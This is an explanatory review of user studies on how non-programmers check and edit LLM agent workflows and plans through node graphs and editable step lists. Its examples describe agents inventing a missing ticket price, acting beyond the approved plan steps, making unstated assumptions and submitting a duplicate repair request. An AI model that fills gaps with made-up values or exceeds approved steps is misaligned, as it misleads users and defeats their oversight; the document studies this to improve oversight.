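# How non-programmers correct LLM agent workflows through graphical interfaces, and what user studies show about oversight

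## Agent workflows, non-programmers and direct manipulation

An agent workflow splits a task into steps. A large language model carries out each step with its own instructions and tools, then passes the output to the steps that need it. One step might search the web, another pull prices out of the pages it found, and a third do the arithmetic. People use such workflows to sort email, extract figures from invoices and draft reports, and many of them do not write code. When a workflow gets something wrong, they need to see which step failed and fix it. To help them do this, several research systems and commercial platforms show the steps as boxes joined by arrows, which the user can open, edit or reconnect.

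### What an agent workflow consists of

The basic unit of an agent workflow is a language model with added capabilities. *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, lists these as retrieval, tools and memory. A tool is software that the model can call, such as a search engine or a calculator. The instructions for each step are ordinary text that describes its task.

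Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code fixes the path between model calls, from agents, in which the model chooses its own path as it runs. The systems relevant here fall between the two. A language model acting as a planner divides the user's request into subtasks and assigns each one to an agent. The run then follows this plan, so a person can read and change the plan before the run starts.

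*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a prototype with one planner and four agents that specialise in code, mathematics, web search and commonsense reasoning. *AIPOM* (Kim, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system from the same laboratory, in which the planner chooses from a registry of each agent's capabilities, inputs and outputs.

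Both systems draw the plan as a graph. Each node is a step, and each edge, drawn as an arrow, shows which step's output another step uses. An AIPOM node holds the task description, the agent's name, the expected inputs and the outputs. People can edit this plan graph before or during a run. It has no loops, so no step depends on its own output, and anyone can trace the answer back along the arrows to everything that fed into it.

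In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analysed 6,003 public workflows from n8n, a platform where people build automations in a visual editor. About 23% were simple chains, 22% branched and merged, and 19% contained loops. In 68%, the model's output could reach an outside service, such as email or a database, without human approval. Fewer than 3% had an approval step before such an action. These workflows are published templates, many of them probably demonstrations, so they show how people design workflows but not how the workflows behave in use.

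A trace is the record of what the agents did during a run: messages, tool calls, screenshots and intermediate outputs. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) use the word in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* for everything a system displays about its progress, including summaries and citations. In AMBIPOM, each node has its own trace, whose contents depend on the agent. The search agent's trace contains the queries, retrieved results and summaries, while the mathematics agent's trace contains the expressions and computed values.

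### A family, a museum and a wrong price

Suppose a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, plans to visit a museum four times in a year and wants to know whether annual passes would save them money, and how much. The question is modelled on an aquarium task that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave to participants, but the prices here are invented. A day ticket costs 40 for an adult and 30 for a child, and an annual pass costs 100 for an adult and 70 for a child. Children under 3 enter free, so the two-year-old needs neither.

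A planner could divide this into four nodes:

| Node | What it uses | Output with the true child price | Output if the agent guesses 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find day prices | Museum website | Adult 40, child 30 | Adult 40, child 20 |
| 2. Find pass prices | Museum website | Adult 100, child 70 | Adult 100, child 70 |
| 3. Cost four visits | Node 1 | 4 × (40 + 40 + 30) = 440 | 4 × (40 + 40 + 20) = 400 |
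| 4. Compute the saving | Nodes 2 and 3 | 440 − 270 = 170 | 400 − 270 = 130 |

The graph's edges go from node 1 to node 3, node 3 to node 4, and node 2 to node 4. The 270 is the price of two adult passes and one child pass.

Suppose that the agent at node 1 finds the adult price but not the child price, and fills in 20 for the missing value. Every later node works correctly, including the multiplication at node 3 and the subtraction at node 4, but an error of 10 on one ticket becomes an error of 40 in the answer. The answer, 130, still looks plausible because it is positive and about the right size. It also supports the right advice, since the passes pay for themselves on the third visit with either price. The error doesn't matter to a family that only wants a yes or no, but a family that puts 130 into its budget will be out by 40, and changes to nodes 2, 3 or 4 won't fix the wrong price.

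In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from early errors by planting them in six types of workflow that answered multi-step questions about Wikipedia articles, using three language models. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared task input received the same error, but by only about 2 to 4 points when the error entered at a single agent.

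So one local mistake often does little damage. But the six types included workflows in which agents vote or debate, where the other agents may outweigh the one that is wrong. In the museum workflow, node 3 gets the child price only from node 1, so the full error is carried into the answer.

### Who counts as a non-programmer

A non-programmer here is someone who knows the subject of the task but does not write code, such as a business user who automates invoices, an analyst who works in spreadsheets, or a designer who wants a stream of product images sorted. A parent who took a five-year-old to the museum last month knows that the ticket cost 30, and is a better authority on the price than the agent at node 1. But that parent cannot be expected to open the file in which n8n stores a workflow, a long structured text in a data format called JSON, and find the right field.

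The line between programmers and non-programmers is blurred, since a spreadsheet formula is already a small program. The distinction still matters when interpreting the evidence, because most of the user studies recruited people with technical backgrounds.

### Direct manipulation

People hoped to control computers without programming them long before language models existed. In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tried to explain why some programs delighted their users while most were only grudgingly accepted. He studied programs including full-screen text editors, video games and the early spreadsheet VisiCalc, and drew four principles from them, each of which has a counterpart in the museum workflow.

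1. The object of interest stays visible all the time. The four nodes and their prices remain on the screen during and after the run, where a chat window would scroll them away.
2. Physical actions and labelled buttons replace complicated syntax. The parent clicks on the 20 in node 1 and types 30. AIPOM permits exactly this: users can overwrite an intermediate output, leave the plan as it is and rerun the later steps with the new value. They add an edge by dragging from one node's output to a compatible input.
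3. Operations are quick, small and reversible, and their effect shows at once. After the correction 400 turns into 440 and 130 into 170, and an undo command brings the old values back.
4. People can start with very little knowledge and learn the rest in layers. Correcting a price does not require knowing how to add a node or assign a different agent.

The third principle fits agent workflows least well. VisiCalc recalculated a column the moment a number changed, but a node that calls a language model takes longer and may produce a different result the second time. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said the agent's slowness was a major annoyance. Undo can restore a graph, but it cannot recall an email that a node has already sent.

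*Instrumental Interaction* (2024), a handbook chapter on the successors of direct manipulation, points out that Shneiderman never defined the "object of interest" in the first principle. The object is obvious in a text editor but not in an agent workflow. The parent cares about the saving and perhaps the ticket prices, but the graph shows boxes labelled with step names. A graph could satisfy all four principles for the boxes and still hide the 20.

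Shneiderman concluded that the usefulness of a picture depends critically on what it contains. Query-by-Example, a database tool in which users fill in a sample of the table they want, took many non-programmers less than half an hour to learn at a basic level. But in a series of experiments, people who had a detailed flowchart of a program were no better at understanding, debugging or changing it than people who had only the code. In another experiment, documentation of a program's data helped more than documentation of the order in which its instructions ran.

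That old warning about conventional programs is a reason to prefer edges that show which data moves between steps over arrows that show only which step comes next, though it does not settle the question for plan graphs.

### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) asked why direct manipulation feels direct and whether its benefits came with drawbacks. They explained much of the feeling by the mental effort that an interface saves, and they located that effort in two gaps. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and how the system requires them to express it. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to judge whether they have reached their goal.

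They illustrate the second gulf with a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but the gauge shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it for a while and work out the rate.

A bare answer of 130 puts the parent in the same position. They would have to add 270, divide by four and subtract the price of two adult tickets to find the estimated child price of 20. Few people will do that when the answer looks reasonable. A node that displays "child 20, estimated" closes most of the gulf of evaluation.

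Once the parent knows that the price should be 30, they face the gulf of execution. In a chat window, they must describe which number to change and hope the model leaves everything else alone, whereas in the graph they can overwrite the 20. Chat can be easier for other changes, such as "assume that we only go at weekends", which the graph may have no box for.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, found both gulfs when they watched eight people work with a spreadsheet agent that paused after every step. Four complained that they could see a calculation's values but not its logic, even though the tool highlighted the cells that had changed. Five hesitated to edit a step because they could not predict how the edit would affect later ones. This second problem is specific to workflows whose steps depend on one another, and it deters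 people even though the edit itself is easy to make.

The same researchers use a third term, the gulf of envisioning, for the difficulty of forming a goal and imagining what one could ask for. For example, a parent who has not thought to ask whether local residents pay less will not find that question in a diagram of four steps.

Hutchins and colleagues opened their paper by imagining a statistics program with an interface very close to a plan graph. The user draws lines from columns of data to the axes of a graph icon, and erases them if the result is not what they wanted. They wrote that such a system requires expertise in the task but only minimal knowledge of computing. Workflow editors for non-programmers are now designed on the same premise.

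They acknowledged, however, that direct manipulation works well for a single object but badly for a whole class of objects. For example, changing 20 to 30 corrects one price for one family but does not express the rule "never guess a missing price". They thought a written script was better for repetitive work, and said they knew of no really useful programming environment built on direct manipulation. A good interface also does not supply knowledge of the task. Someone who doesn't know what the museum charges for a five-year-old can't tell from looking at the 20 whether it is right.

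### Checking the outcome and checking the process

A user can check the museum answer by its outcome or by its process. Outcome checking means looking at the final result and deciding whether to accept it, in this case whether a saving of 130 is believable. Process checking means looking at what each step used, assumed and produced. He et al. call these outcome-based and process-oriented supervision. They object to outcome-based supervision because users who cannot see the intermediate states can hardly tell where a failure arose, and so cannot correct only that part.

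Sabouri and colleagues add that an error that is easy to see at its own step becomes invisible in the aggregate. In the museum example, anyone can check a child price of 20 against the museum's price list in a few seconds, but verifying the total of 130 requires doing the whole task again.

A correct outcome can also mislead. Yu and colleagues note that very different patterns of adopting and correcting errors can lead to the same verdict on the final answer. If the workflow charged 20 for the five-year-old and, by a second mistake, 10 for the toddler, a visit would cost 110, four visits would cost 440, and the saving would be 170. That answer is correct only by luck, and the next family to use the workflow may get a wrong one.

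People who check the process can also miss faults, and this risk is easy to overlook when the process appears as a neat diagram. The plan graph is identical in the good run and the bad run, with four sensible steps joined in the right order. The fault shows only in the output of node 1 and perhaps in its trace. A person can therefore review and approve the plan carefully without checking that each step did its job.

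Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a list of the agent's steps is overwhelmingly long if it is detailed enough to expose errors, but a summary can hide those errors.

### How researchers measure oversight

Accuracy is the share of judgements or results that are correct. Rejecting the 130 may count as correct, or a stricter standard may require the participant to arrive at 170. Time is how long the participant takes to reach a decision or finish a correction. Some studies also count particular mistakes. Kim and colleagues, for instance, recorded false acceptance, the rate at which participants accepted incorrect plans as correct.

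To measure effort, many researchers use NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. According to NASA, it combines a person's own ratings on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and effort, into one workload score.

Trust ratings record how much participants say they trust a system or feel confident in its answer. The aim is calibrated trust, which is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong, so a high rating is not a good result in itself. One way to fail at this is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output, as the parent does when writing down 130.

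An effect size expresses the difference between two interfaces on a common scale. Hedges' g is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results), reduced slightly to correct for small samples. About 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The sign shows the direction of the difference. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report −0.65 for the time needed to find errors, which means participants were faster with the new interface by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

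Many of the comparisons come from within-subjects studies, in which each participant uses every interface. This removes much of the noise from differences between people, so researchers can work with small groups. Even so, any effect size measured with only twelve participants, such as that −0.65, has a wide margin of uncertainty.

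## Turning a task into a workflow that can be edited

The museum example began with a finished graph of four nodes, but somebody has to produce that graph. A non-programmer can draw it in a visual editor, describe the task in words and have a language model generate it, or carry out the task once while software records the actions and infers the steps. All three methods produce nodes and edges that a person can change, but they differ in how much of the procedure the person must work out in advance and how closely they look at the steps they may later have to correct.

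### Drawing the workflow by hand

A visual builder starts with an empty canvas and a list of node types. The user drags a node onto the canvas, fills in its settings and draws a line to the next node. For a language-model step, the settings are mostly a written instruction and a choice of tools. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) lists n8n and OpenAI's Agent Builder among node-based tools of this kind.

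OpenAI released Agent Builder in October 2025 as part of AgentKit, a set of tools for building agents. *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) includes a picture of a customer-service workflow. A guardrail first checks the customer's message for attempts to trick the model. An agent then classifies the message, and an if/else node sends it to an agent for returns, customer retention or general information. A second guardrail looks for invented facts. Users could try a workflow in a preview and keep its earlier versions.

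To build the museum workflow on such a canvas, the parent would already need to know that the task has four parts and that the cost of four visits depends on the day prices but not the pass prices. In *ALLOY*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue that n8n and Dify, another visual platform, lower the technical barrier but still rely on people being able to translate what they know how to do into logical steps.

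OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products due for withdrawal, gives 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for Agent Builder, less than fourteen months after its launch. OpenAI advised customers to move to its Agents SDK, which requires code, or to Workspace Agents in ChatGPT, which people instruct in ordinary language. A non-programmer who had drawn a workflow in Agent Builder would therefore have to go back to describing it in words. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer who used the product for several clients complained that running the backend themselves would make it uneconomic.

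### LangChain's objection

The day after OpenAI launched Agent Builder, Harrison Chase, the head of LangChain, explained in *Not Another Workflow Builder* (2025) why his company had never made a visual builder, although customers had asked for one from the start. He argued that the average non-technical user still finds these tools hard to use, and that complex tasks soon turn into "a mess of nodes and edges". He expected simple tasks to go instead to a single agent with a prompt and some tools, and complex ones to code, which language models were making cheaper to write.

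LangChain has a commercial interest in this argument. It makes LangGraph, the code library that Chase recommends for complex workflows, and sells LangSmith, a service for developers that is advertised on the same page. But Chase notes that n8n and other builders run on LangChain's software, and he concedes that they solve a real problem for non-technical users. He gives no data for either objection.

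OpenAI later advised its customers to choose between code and plain language, which closely fits his prediction. But this is weak evidence about laypeople, because OpenAI had aimed the product at developers and businesses. The AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder* entry also lists developers as the product's users.

There is better evidence on the first objection, some of it from a study of LangChain's own visual tool, LangGraph Studio. In *FLOWFORGE*, Hao, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked nine people who already knew about multi-agent workflows to build one that writes the script for a 25-second video about a research paper. Each person used both LangGraph Studio and FlowForge, a research prototype that proposes several ways to divide the task and lets the user pick and edit one. They had a first working workflow after an average of 9.9 minutes with FlowForge and 18.0 minutes with LangGraph Studio,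 where two people did not finish one within the 25 minutes allowed.

Even informed users evidently find it hard to start from an empty canvas, so Chase is at least partly right. But FlowForge also shows its workflows as nodes and edges, so the diagram alone can't explain the difficulty. More likely, users struggle because they have to invent the steps.

Li and colleagues had a better result for drawing. After a short tutorial, twelve people each built one workflow by hand for an everyday task, such as planning a weekend trip, and ten were satisfied with the output of their first attempt. They were 20 to 24 years old and eleven had used web agents before, but Li and colleagues do not report whether the participants could program.

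Neither study tests the second objection. Workflows in the FlowForge study had fewer than four subtasks on average, too few to become tangled. Tang and colleagues analysed n8n templates, many of which branch or loop, so the question matters in practice.

### The gap between programmers and laypeople

*A Low-Code Approach for the Automatic Personalization of Conversational Agents* (Conrardy, Capozucca and Cabot, 2026) compared the two groups in a small pilot with four people experienced in software development and modelling and four laypeople. Three of the laypeople had never programmed, and the fourth had programmed only a little. All eight worked with a diagram of a gym chatbot, in which each box is a state of the conversation. They explained the finished diagram to the supervisor, described two types of user (an elderly person and a paraplegic person), and generated a version of the chatbot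 for each.

| Average result | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Usability (SUS, 0–100) | 92.5 | 78.75 |
| Ease of use (0–100) | 96.6 | 71.6 |
| Usefulness (0–100) | 95 | 85 |
| Completion time (minutes) | 39.75 | 43.25 |
| Interventions | 2.25 | 3.75 |

The System Usability Scale (SUS) is a standard questionnaire. The laypeople took only slightly longer but needed two thirds more interventions, so Conrardy and colleagues are generous in concluding that the two groups performed similarly. The researchers also noticed that users did not always realise they had to link elements in the profile editor, a basic operation in any graph.

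The gap may be larger in ordinary use. The participants knew the supervisor, had detailed written instructions, and did not have to draw the conversation diagram from scratch. Each group had only four people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The chatbot was also simpler than a workflow in which several agents pass work to each other.

### Describing the task in words

A language model can propose the steps of a workflow when users have difficulty inventing them. *AIAP* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a builder in which the user types a request such as "check whether there are people in these images and send me the results". One model rewrites the request if it is vague, and another splits it into steps. The user sees the steps as a short list and approves them before they become nodes. The builder also marks the nouns in each instruction as data and the verbs as actions.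 If a piece of data has no file or web address attached, the node highlights it, and the user can drag in a spreadsheet to supply it. Other models choose the software service that will perform each action.

In a first study, 22 people watched a researcher demonstrate three tasks and then completed them. They reported a low workload, 17.26 out of 100 on NASA-TLX, and rated the system's usability at 72.65 on SUS, a good score. Their confidence in using the system was lower, at 62.12. One participant found it ironic that the absence of code left them unsure whether the workflow would do what they wanted.

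An and colleagues then revised the system and asked ten new people to build whatever they liked. Participants rated its efficiency at 2.1 on a scale from −3 to 3, but its dependability at only 0.9, the lowest of six qualities. One participant complained that nearly identical inputs gave slightly different outputs.

"Non-expert" in this study means someone who does not specialise in AI, and the first group included three software developers. The study did not compare the tool with another interface, and its questionnaires measured how people felt about the tool, not whether their workflows were correct.

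Zhang and Arawjo (2025) measured both in *ChainBuddy* and got conflicting results. They first released this work in 2024, using models from that year such as GPT-4o. ChainBuddy is an assistant inside ChainForge, a visual tool for comparing prompts and language models. It asks the user up to three questions at a time about their goal, then generates a starting workflow in 10 to 20 seconds. Twelve people used ChainForge with and without the assistant to set up workflows for finding the best prompt for a job, such as making emails more professional.

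Participants found the work less mentally demanding and felt more confident when they had the assistant, but they rated their own success about the same with or without it. Experts who did not know which workflows were made with the assistant rated the assisted ones significantly higher. All but one of the assisted workflows compared two prompts, which was the point of the task, but two thirds of the unassisted ones did not.

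The experts had graded other ChainBuddy workflows earlier, so they may have recognised its style. But whether a workflow compares two prompts is a matter of fact. Most participants who left out the comparison did not notice that this made their work worse. Ten of the twelve participants came from computer science or engineering, so there is little reason to expect laypeople to judge better.

This result weakens every study that relies on people's satisfaction with their own workflows, including An and colleagues' and part of Li and colleagues'. It also points to a drawback of generating workflows for people. Eight of the twelve participants made only minimal edits to what ChainBuddy gave them. In the one case where the generated workflow failed to compare two prompts, the participant did not fix it. Newer models would probably make that mistake less often, but a person who accepts a good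 draft without much thought will tend to accept a bad one too. Checking and changing a generated plan before it runs is therefore a separate task from generating it.

### Demonstrating the task

People can often do a task on the web without being able to say exactly how. A parent who buys museum tickets every year knows which page has the child price, but might not think to mention that page in a prompt. In programming by demonstration, which long predates language models, the user performs the task and software derives a program from the actions. Early versions for the web often broke when a site changed its layout.

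Li and colleagues' system, Alloy, is a Chrome extension that uses language models to work out the goal behind a user's actions, so that an agent can pursue it on a page that looks different.

1. The user does the task as usual. Alloy records clicks, selected and typed text, submitted forms and visits to new pages, together with details of each page element involved. It filters out actions that carry little information, such as clicks on an empty background.
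2. One model extracts the user's goals and constraints from the recording and keeps concrete values exactly as they appeared. Another groups the actions into phases. A third combines the two analyses into a graph of subtasks, which grows while the user is still working.
3. Each node receives a name, a set of tools and a written prompt that covers its purpose, inputs, outputs and steps. When the workflow runs, a separate browser agent carries out each node. Nodes that do not depend on each other run at the same time.
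4. The user can add, delete or reconnect nodes, rewrite a node's prompt, or record a single node again.
5. To reuse the workflow, the user types what should change, such as a different brand of phone. Alloy swaps the specific values and keeps the structure.

Each of the study's twelve participants did three tasks, one with Alloy, one by drawing a workflow by hand, and one by prompting a single agent. The tasks rotated, so only four people did each task with each method. The table shows how many were satisfied with the result of their first attempt.

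| Task | Alloy | Drawn by hand | Prompted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post about a trip on social media (easy) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Plan a weekend trip (medium) | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Collect news on US visa rules (hard) | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Li and colleagues conclude that Alloy outperformed both alternatives and that its advantage emerged as tasks became more complex, but the results from the first attempts do not support this. Drawing by hand did slightly better than Alloy overall, and the prompted agent fell behind Alloy only on the easy task. On the two harder tasks, Alloy satisfied five of eight people and each alternative satisfied six. With numbers this small, all these differences could be due to chance.

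The evidence for Alloy comes from participants' ratings. On the two harder tasks, they rated Alloy's cognitive demand at 1.75 out of 7, compared with 3.50 for the prompted agent, and their overall experience at 6.13, compared with 4.00. Both differences were statistically significant, but the differences in mental demand, time pressure and stress were not.

Li and colleagues also report that people found it significantly easier to set up a task by hand than by prompting (5.63 against 4.5). However, the only test result they give fits the comparison between Alloy and prompting instead. The published averages and spreads for hand-drawing and prompting give a t value of about 1.4, well short of significance with eight ratings on each side. So demonstration felt easier than prompting, but the study does not establish that it produced better workflows than drawing. The study also did not test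 the approach of AIAP and ChainBuddy, which generate a graph from a description, because its prompted agent was a single node.

Participants made different kinds of corrections before and after a run. Before a run, they changed the workflow's structure, for example by reconnecting steps so that two independent searches ran side by side. After a run, they corrected the agent's behaviour. One user saw in the final output that the agent had picked up the wrong departure information for a trip, and rewrote the prompt of the node responsible. When a workflow failed badly, participants corrected both its structure and the agent's behaviour.

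Only two of the twelve participants noticed the graph changing while they demonstrated the task, even though many later said they wanted control over how Alloy generated it. People busy with a task tend not to watch a diagram at the side of the screen, so a live display does not replace a review afterwards.

A demonstration also covers only the case the user showed. If the museum's website listed the child price on the day of the recording, an agent could not learn from the recording what to do when the price is missing. Alloy does not support conditions, loops or error recovery, so the parent would have to write "never guess a missing price" into the node's prompt. Hutchins and colleagues saw the same weakness in direct manipulation.

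### How much detail a node should hold

However a workflow is created, users can only change what its nodes expose. FlowForge separates three levels of detail. At the top level, each node describes a subtask in plain words. The middle level assigns agents to the subtask and sets how they work together, such as having one draft and another review. The lowest level holds each agent's prompt, tools and data sources. Participants told Hao and colleagues that the guidance at the lower two levels was technical, but that the top level made sense without specialised knowledge of AI.

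For a similar reason, Li and colleagues made each node in Alloy represent a subtask. Nodes for single clicks would record exactly what happened, but they would obscure the purpose and tie the workflow to one page layout. Nodes for broad goals would be flexible but might omit a constraint the user cares about. The researchers did not test other levels of detail, but they suggest a design in which a node opens into finer steps when the user needs them.

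If the museum workflow had a single node called "work out whether passes save money", the parent could only rewrite the instruction and hope the result improved. A dozen nodes such as "click on Tickets" would be easy to read, but none would obviously be the place to fix a price. A node called "find day prices" is closer to the right size, but it must also show the estimated price and let the parent overwrite it. If the price appears only inside a prompt or a tool setting, the parent is no better off than if it were in code they couldn't read.

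## Checking and changing the plan before it runs

In a plan-then-execute system, a language model writes out the steps, and a person can add, delete, reorder or rewrite them. The agents start work only once the person approves the plan. Correcting a step before then takes a few seconds of typing. If the person finds a fault later, at least part of the work has to be run again, and the agents may already have made a payment that nobody can reverse. This is a good reason to review plans, but in the largest experiment described here, most people trusted faulty plans, and some made good plans worse by editing them.

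### Editable plans in Cocoa and Magentic-UI

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the agent's plan inside a document editor for scientists. A researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent proposes several plans for answering it. The researcher picks one and edits it like any bulleted list. Each step also has a switch that assigns it to the agent or the researcher.

Editing one step can mean that later steps no longer make sense. If a step that used to find papers now finds authors, the next step can no longer summarise "the papers". Cocoa detects this and replaces the later steps with new ones. This saves work, but one edit can also change steps the person has already checked.

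Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, all from computer science or nearby fields, each used Cocoa for one of their own research questions and a chat window with the same underlying agent for another. They found Cocoa easier to steer, giving it a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for chat. Ratings did not differ significantly for ease of use (4 for Cocoa, 4.5 for chat) or usefulness (3.5 for both). Feng and colleagues conclude that Cocoa improved steering without reducing ease of use, though sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest reduction.

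Participants edited about a third of the 86 steps, added 12 and deleted 4. They could also correct the agent's results during the run, and the chat window had no plan, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from editing the plan beforehand.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. A lead agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan that gives each step a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can edit the steps directly or type a request for changes, and must accept the plan before anything runs.

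The steps are plain sentences in a fixed order, without branches or parallel paths, which makes them easy to read. The plans are also short, with a median of only two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can take several actions within a step and often did more than the step described. A user who approves "find the prices" and "compute the saving" is therefore also approving a good deal of work that the plan doesn't show.

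To test the value of human help, the researchers replaced the person with a second language model. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and code, the system alone completed 30.3%. It completed 51.9% when the simulated user had a human-written plan for each question, and 42.6% when the simulated user had no plan but ran on a stronger model. The researchers call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time. That is doubtful, since real people seldom start with a correct plan. The simulated user with the written plans also helped during the run and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks, so the gain does not measure plan editing alone.

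Twelve real users, all familiar with AI agents, then tried the system on tasks such as working out the savings from annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Seven edited plans before running them, usually to add personal preferences. Three were disappointed that the system did not adopt their changes, and five found the plans wordy or thought the steps contained too much. One said they were lenient with plans because they did not yet understand how the system worked.

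### The Plan-Then-Execute experiment

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how plan review affects results. The researchers analysed data from 248 people aged 18 to 50, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Participants reported moderate experience with language models (3.6 out of 5). They were probably closer to the general public than Cocoa's computer scientists, but the researchers did not report how many could program.

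The six tasks were everyday ones. Nine people in a pilot study rated how risky it felt to leave such tasks to an AI assistant, and the researchers chose three from the riskier half and three from the safer half.

- The high-risk tasks were to make two currency exchanges, pay off a credit card and book a television repair.
- The low-risk tasks were to set weekday alarms with a different time on Thursday, book a return flight and plan a week in Japan.

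All three high-risk tasks had a faulty plan and all three low-risk tasks had a correct one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and every action was simulated.

Participants fell into four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could edit the plan. Another could not, but checked each action during the run and could approve it, give typed feedback or specify a different action. A third group did both, and the last did neither. The researchers used three main measures:

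- Plan quality is the researchers' own rating from 1 to 5. A plan scores 5 if it covers every requirement and includes all the necessary details.
- Execution accuracy is the share of runs that ended in the correct result. Harmless extra actions, such as an additional flight search, did not count against a run.
- Calibrated trust in the plan is the share of correct trust judgements. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Trusting a plan rated 5 counted as correct, and so did distrusting any plan rated lower. The researchers scored trust in the result of the run in the same way.

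The last four columns of the table give execution accuracy as a percentage, according to where participants were involved.

| Task | Original plan quality | Quality after editing | Neither stage | Execution only | Planning only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
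| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Editing the plan helped some participants complete the currency exchange. The original plan put both transactions into one main step, but the agent could perform only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Nobody without access to the plan succeeded, compared with 10 to 13% of those who could edit it. The rest failed even though the tutorial had explained the one-action limit.

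For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting participants check the agent's actions and intervene during the run raised accuracy from 3–6% to 22–23%.

Despite these gains, involving people did not reliably improve results. People involved at both stages got 56% of results right, compared with 54% for people involved at neither, and those who only edited plans did worst. Editing plans also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and lowered people's confidence in the plan.

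Involvement also did not calibrate trust, as calibrated trust in the plan was 50 or 51% in every group. Half the original plans were faulty, so a person who trusted all of them would have scored 50%. Participants who could not edit plans came close to doing that. Averaged over the tasks, 87% of them trusted the faulty plans and 87% trusted the correct ones.

Trust in the finished result was somewhat better calibrated, at 64 to 66%, but involvement again made no significant difference. For the trip to Japan, only 28 to 42% of participants judged the result correctly, depending on the group.

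The score for trust in the plan is limited because it measures whether people could recognise a good plan, which is different from predicting whether the run would work. It counts trust in the credit-card plan as a mistake, although 78% of its fully automatic runs succeeded, and trust in the Japan plan as correct, although 94% of its fully automatic runs failed.

### Why a faulty plan looks right

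He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that people trusted the faulty plans because they were plausible. The plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. The faults were also easy to miss when reading the text.

The television repair plan ended with a harmless-looking step, notifying the user of the reservation number. The agent had no action for this, and in the published example run it submitted a second repair request. The credit-card plan had no step for looking up the full card number, although the user had given only the last five digits. To notice this gap, a reader has to check what each step needs. Participants in this experiment saw the plan as a numbered list. A plan graph could make such a gap easier to see, because the node would have an input with no arrow leading to it.

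A plan can also look complete but depend on an assumption it doesn't state. On the aquarium task, one Magentic-UI user found that the agent had assumed they did not live in Washington State. A step like "Look up ticket prices" would not reveal that assumption, because it makes sense whether or not the family lives there. Another user noticed that the agent was taking prices from somewhere other than the aquarium's official website, but accepted this, saying "I'm just gonna trust it".

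Other faults arise only during the run. In Plan-Then-Execute, 717 runs followed a plan rated 5, and 235 of them still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but filled in a wrong value. In nearly all the rest, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. The invented child price of 20 in the museum example is also a wrong value that no review of the plan would reveal. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a plan review still can't catch the ones they make.

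A trial run can reveal some of these faults earlier. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let 35 people with little robot experience plan kitchen tasks for a two-armed robot and watch each plan in a physics simulation before running it. Participants used three versions of the system. One hid the plan, another showed only its main steps, and the full version let them open and edit every step.

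People felt more in control with the full version than with the version that hid the plan, and they found the robot easier to understand. They also reported a higher workload with the full version than with the one that only let them read the plan (38 against 30 out of 100). Task success did not differ significantly among the three versions. All three included the simulation, so the study does not show how much the simulation helped. As in Plan-Then-Execute, editing took more effort without reliably improving the outcome.

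### How an edit can spoil a good plan

In Plan-Then-Execute, editing significantly lowered the quality of all three plans that were correct to begin with. It affected the alarm plan most. Without plan editing, 89 to 95% of runs set the alarms correctly, compared with 75 to 82% with editing. The true effect may be slightly larger, because the researchers excluded four participants who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

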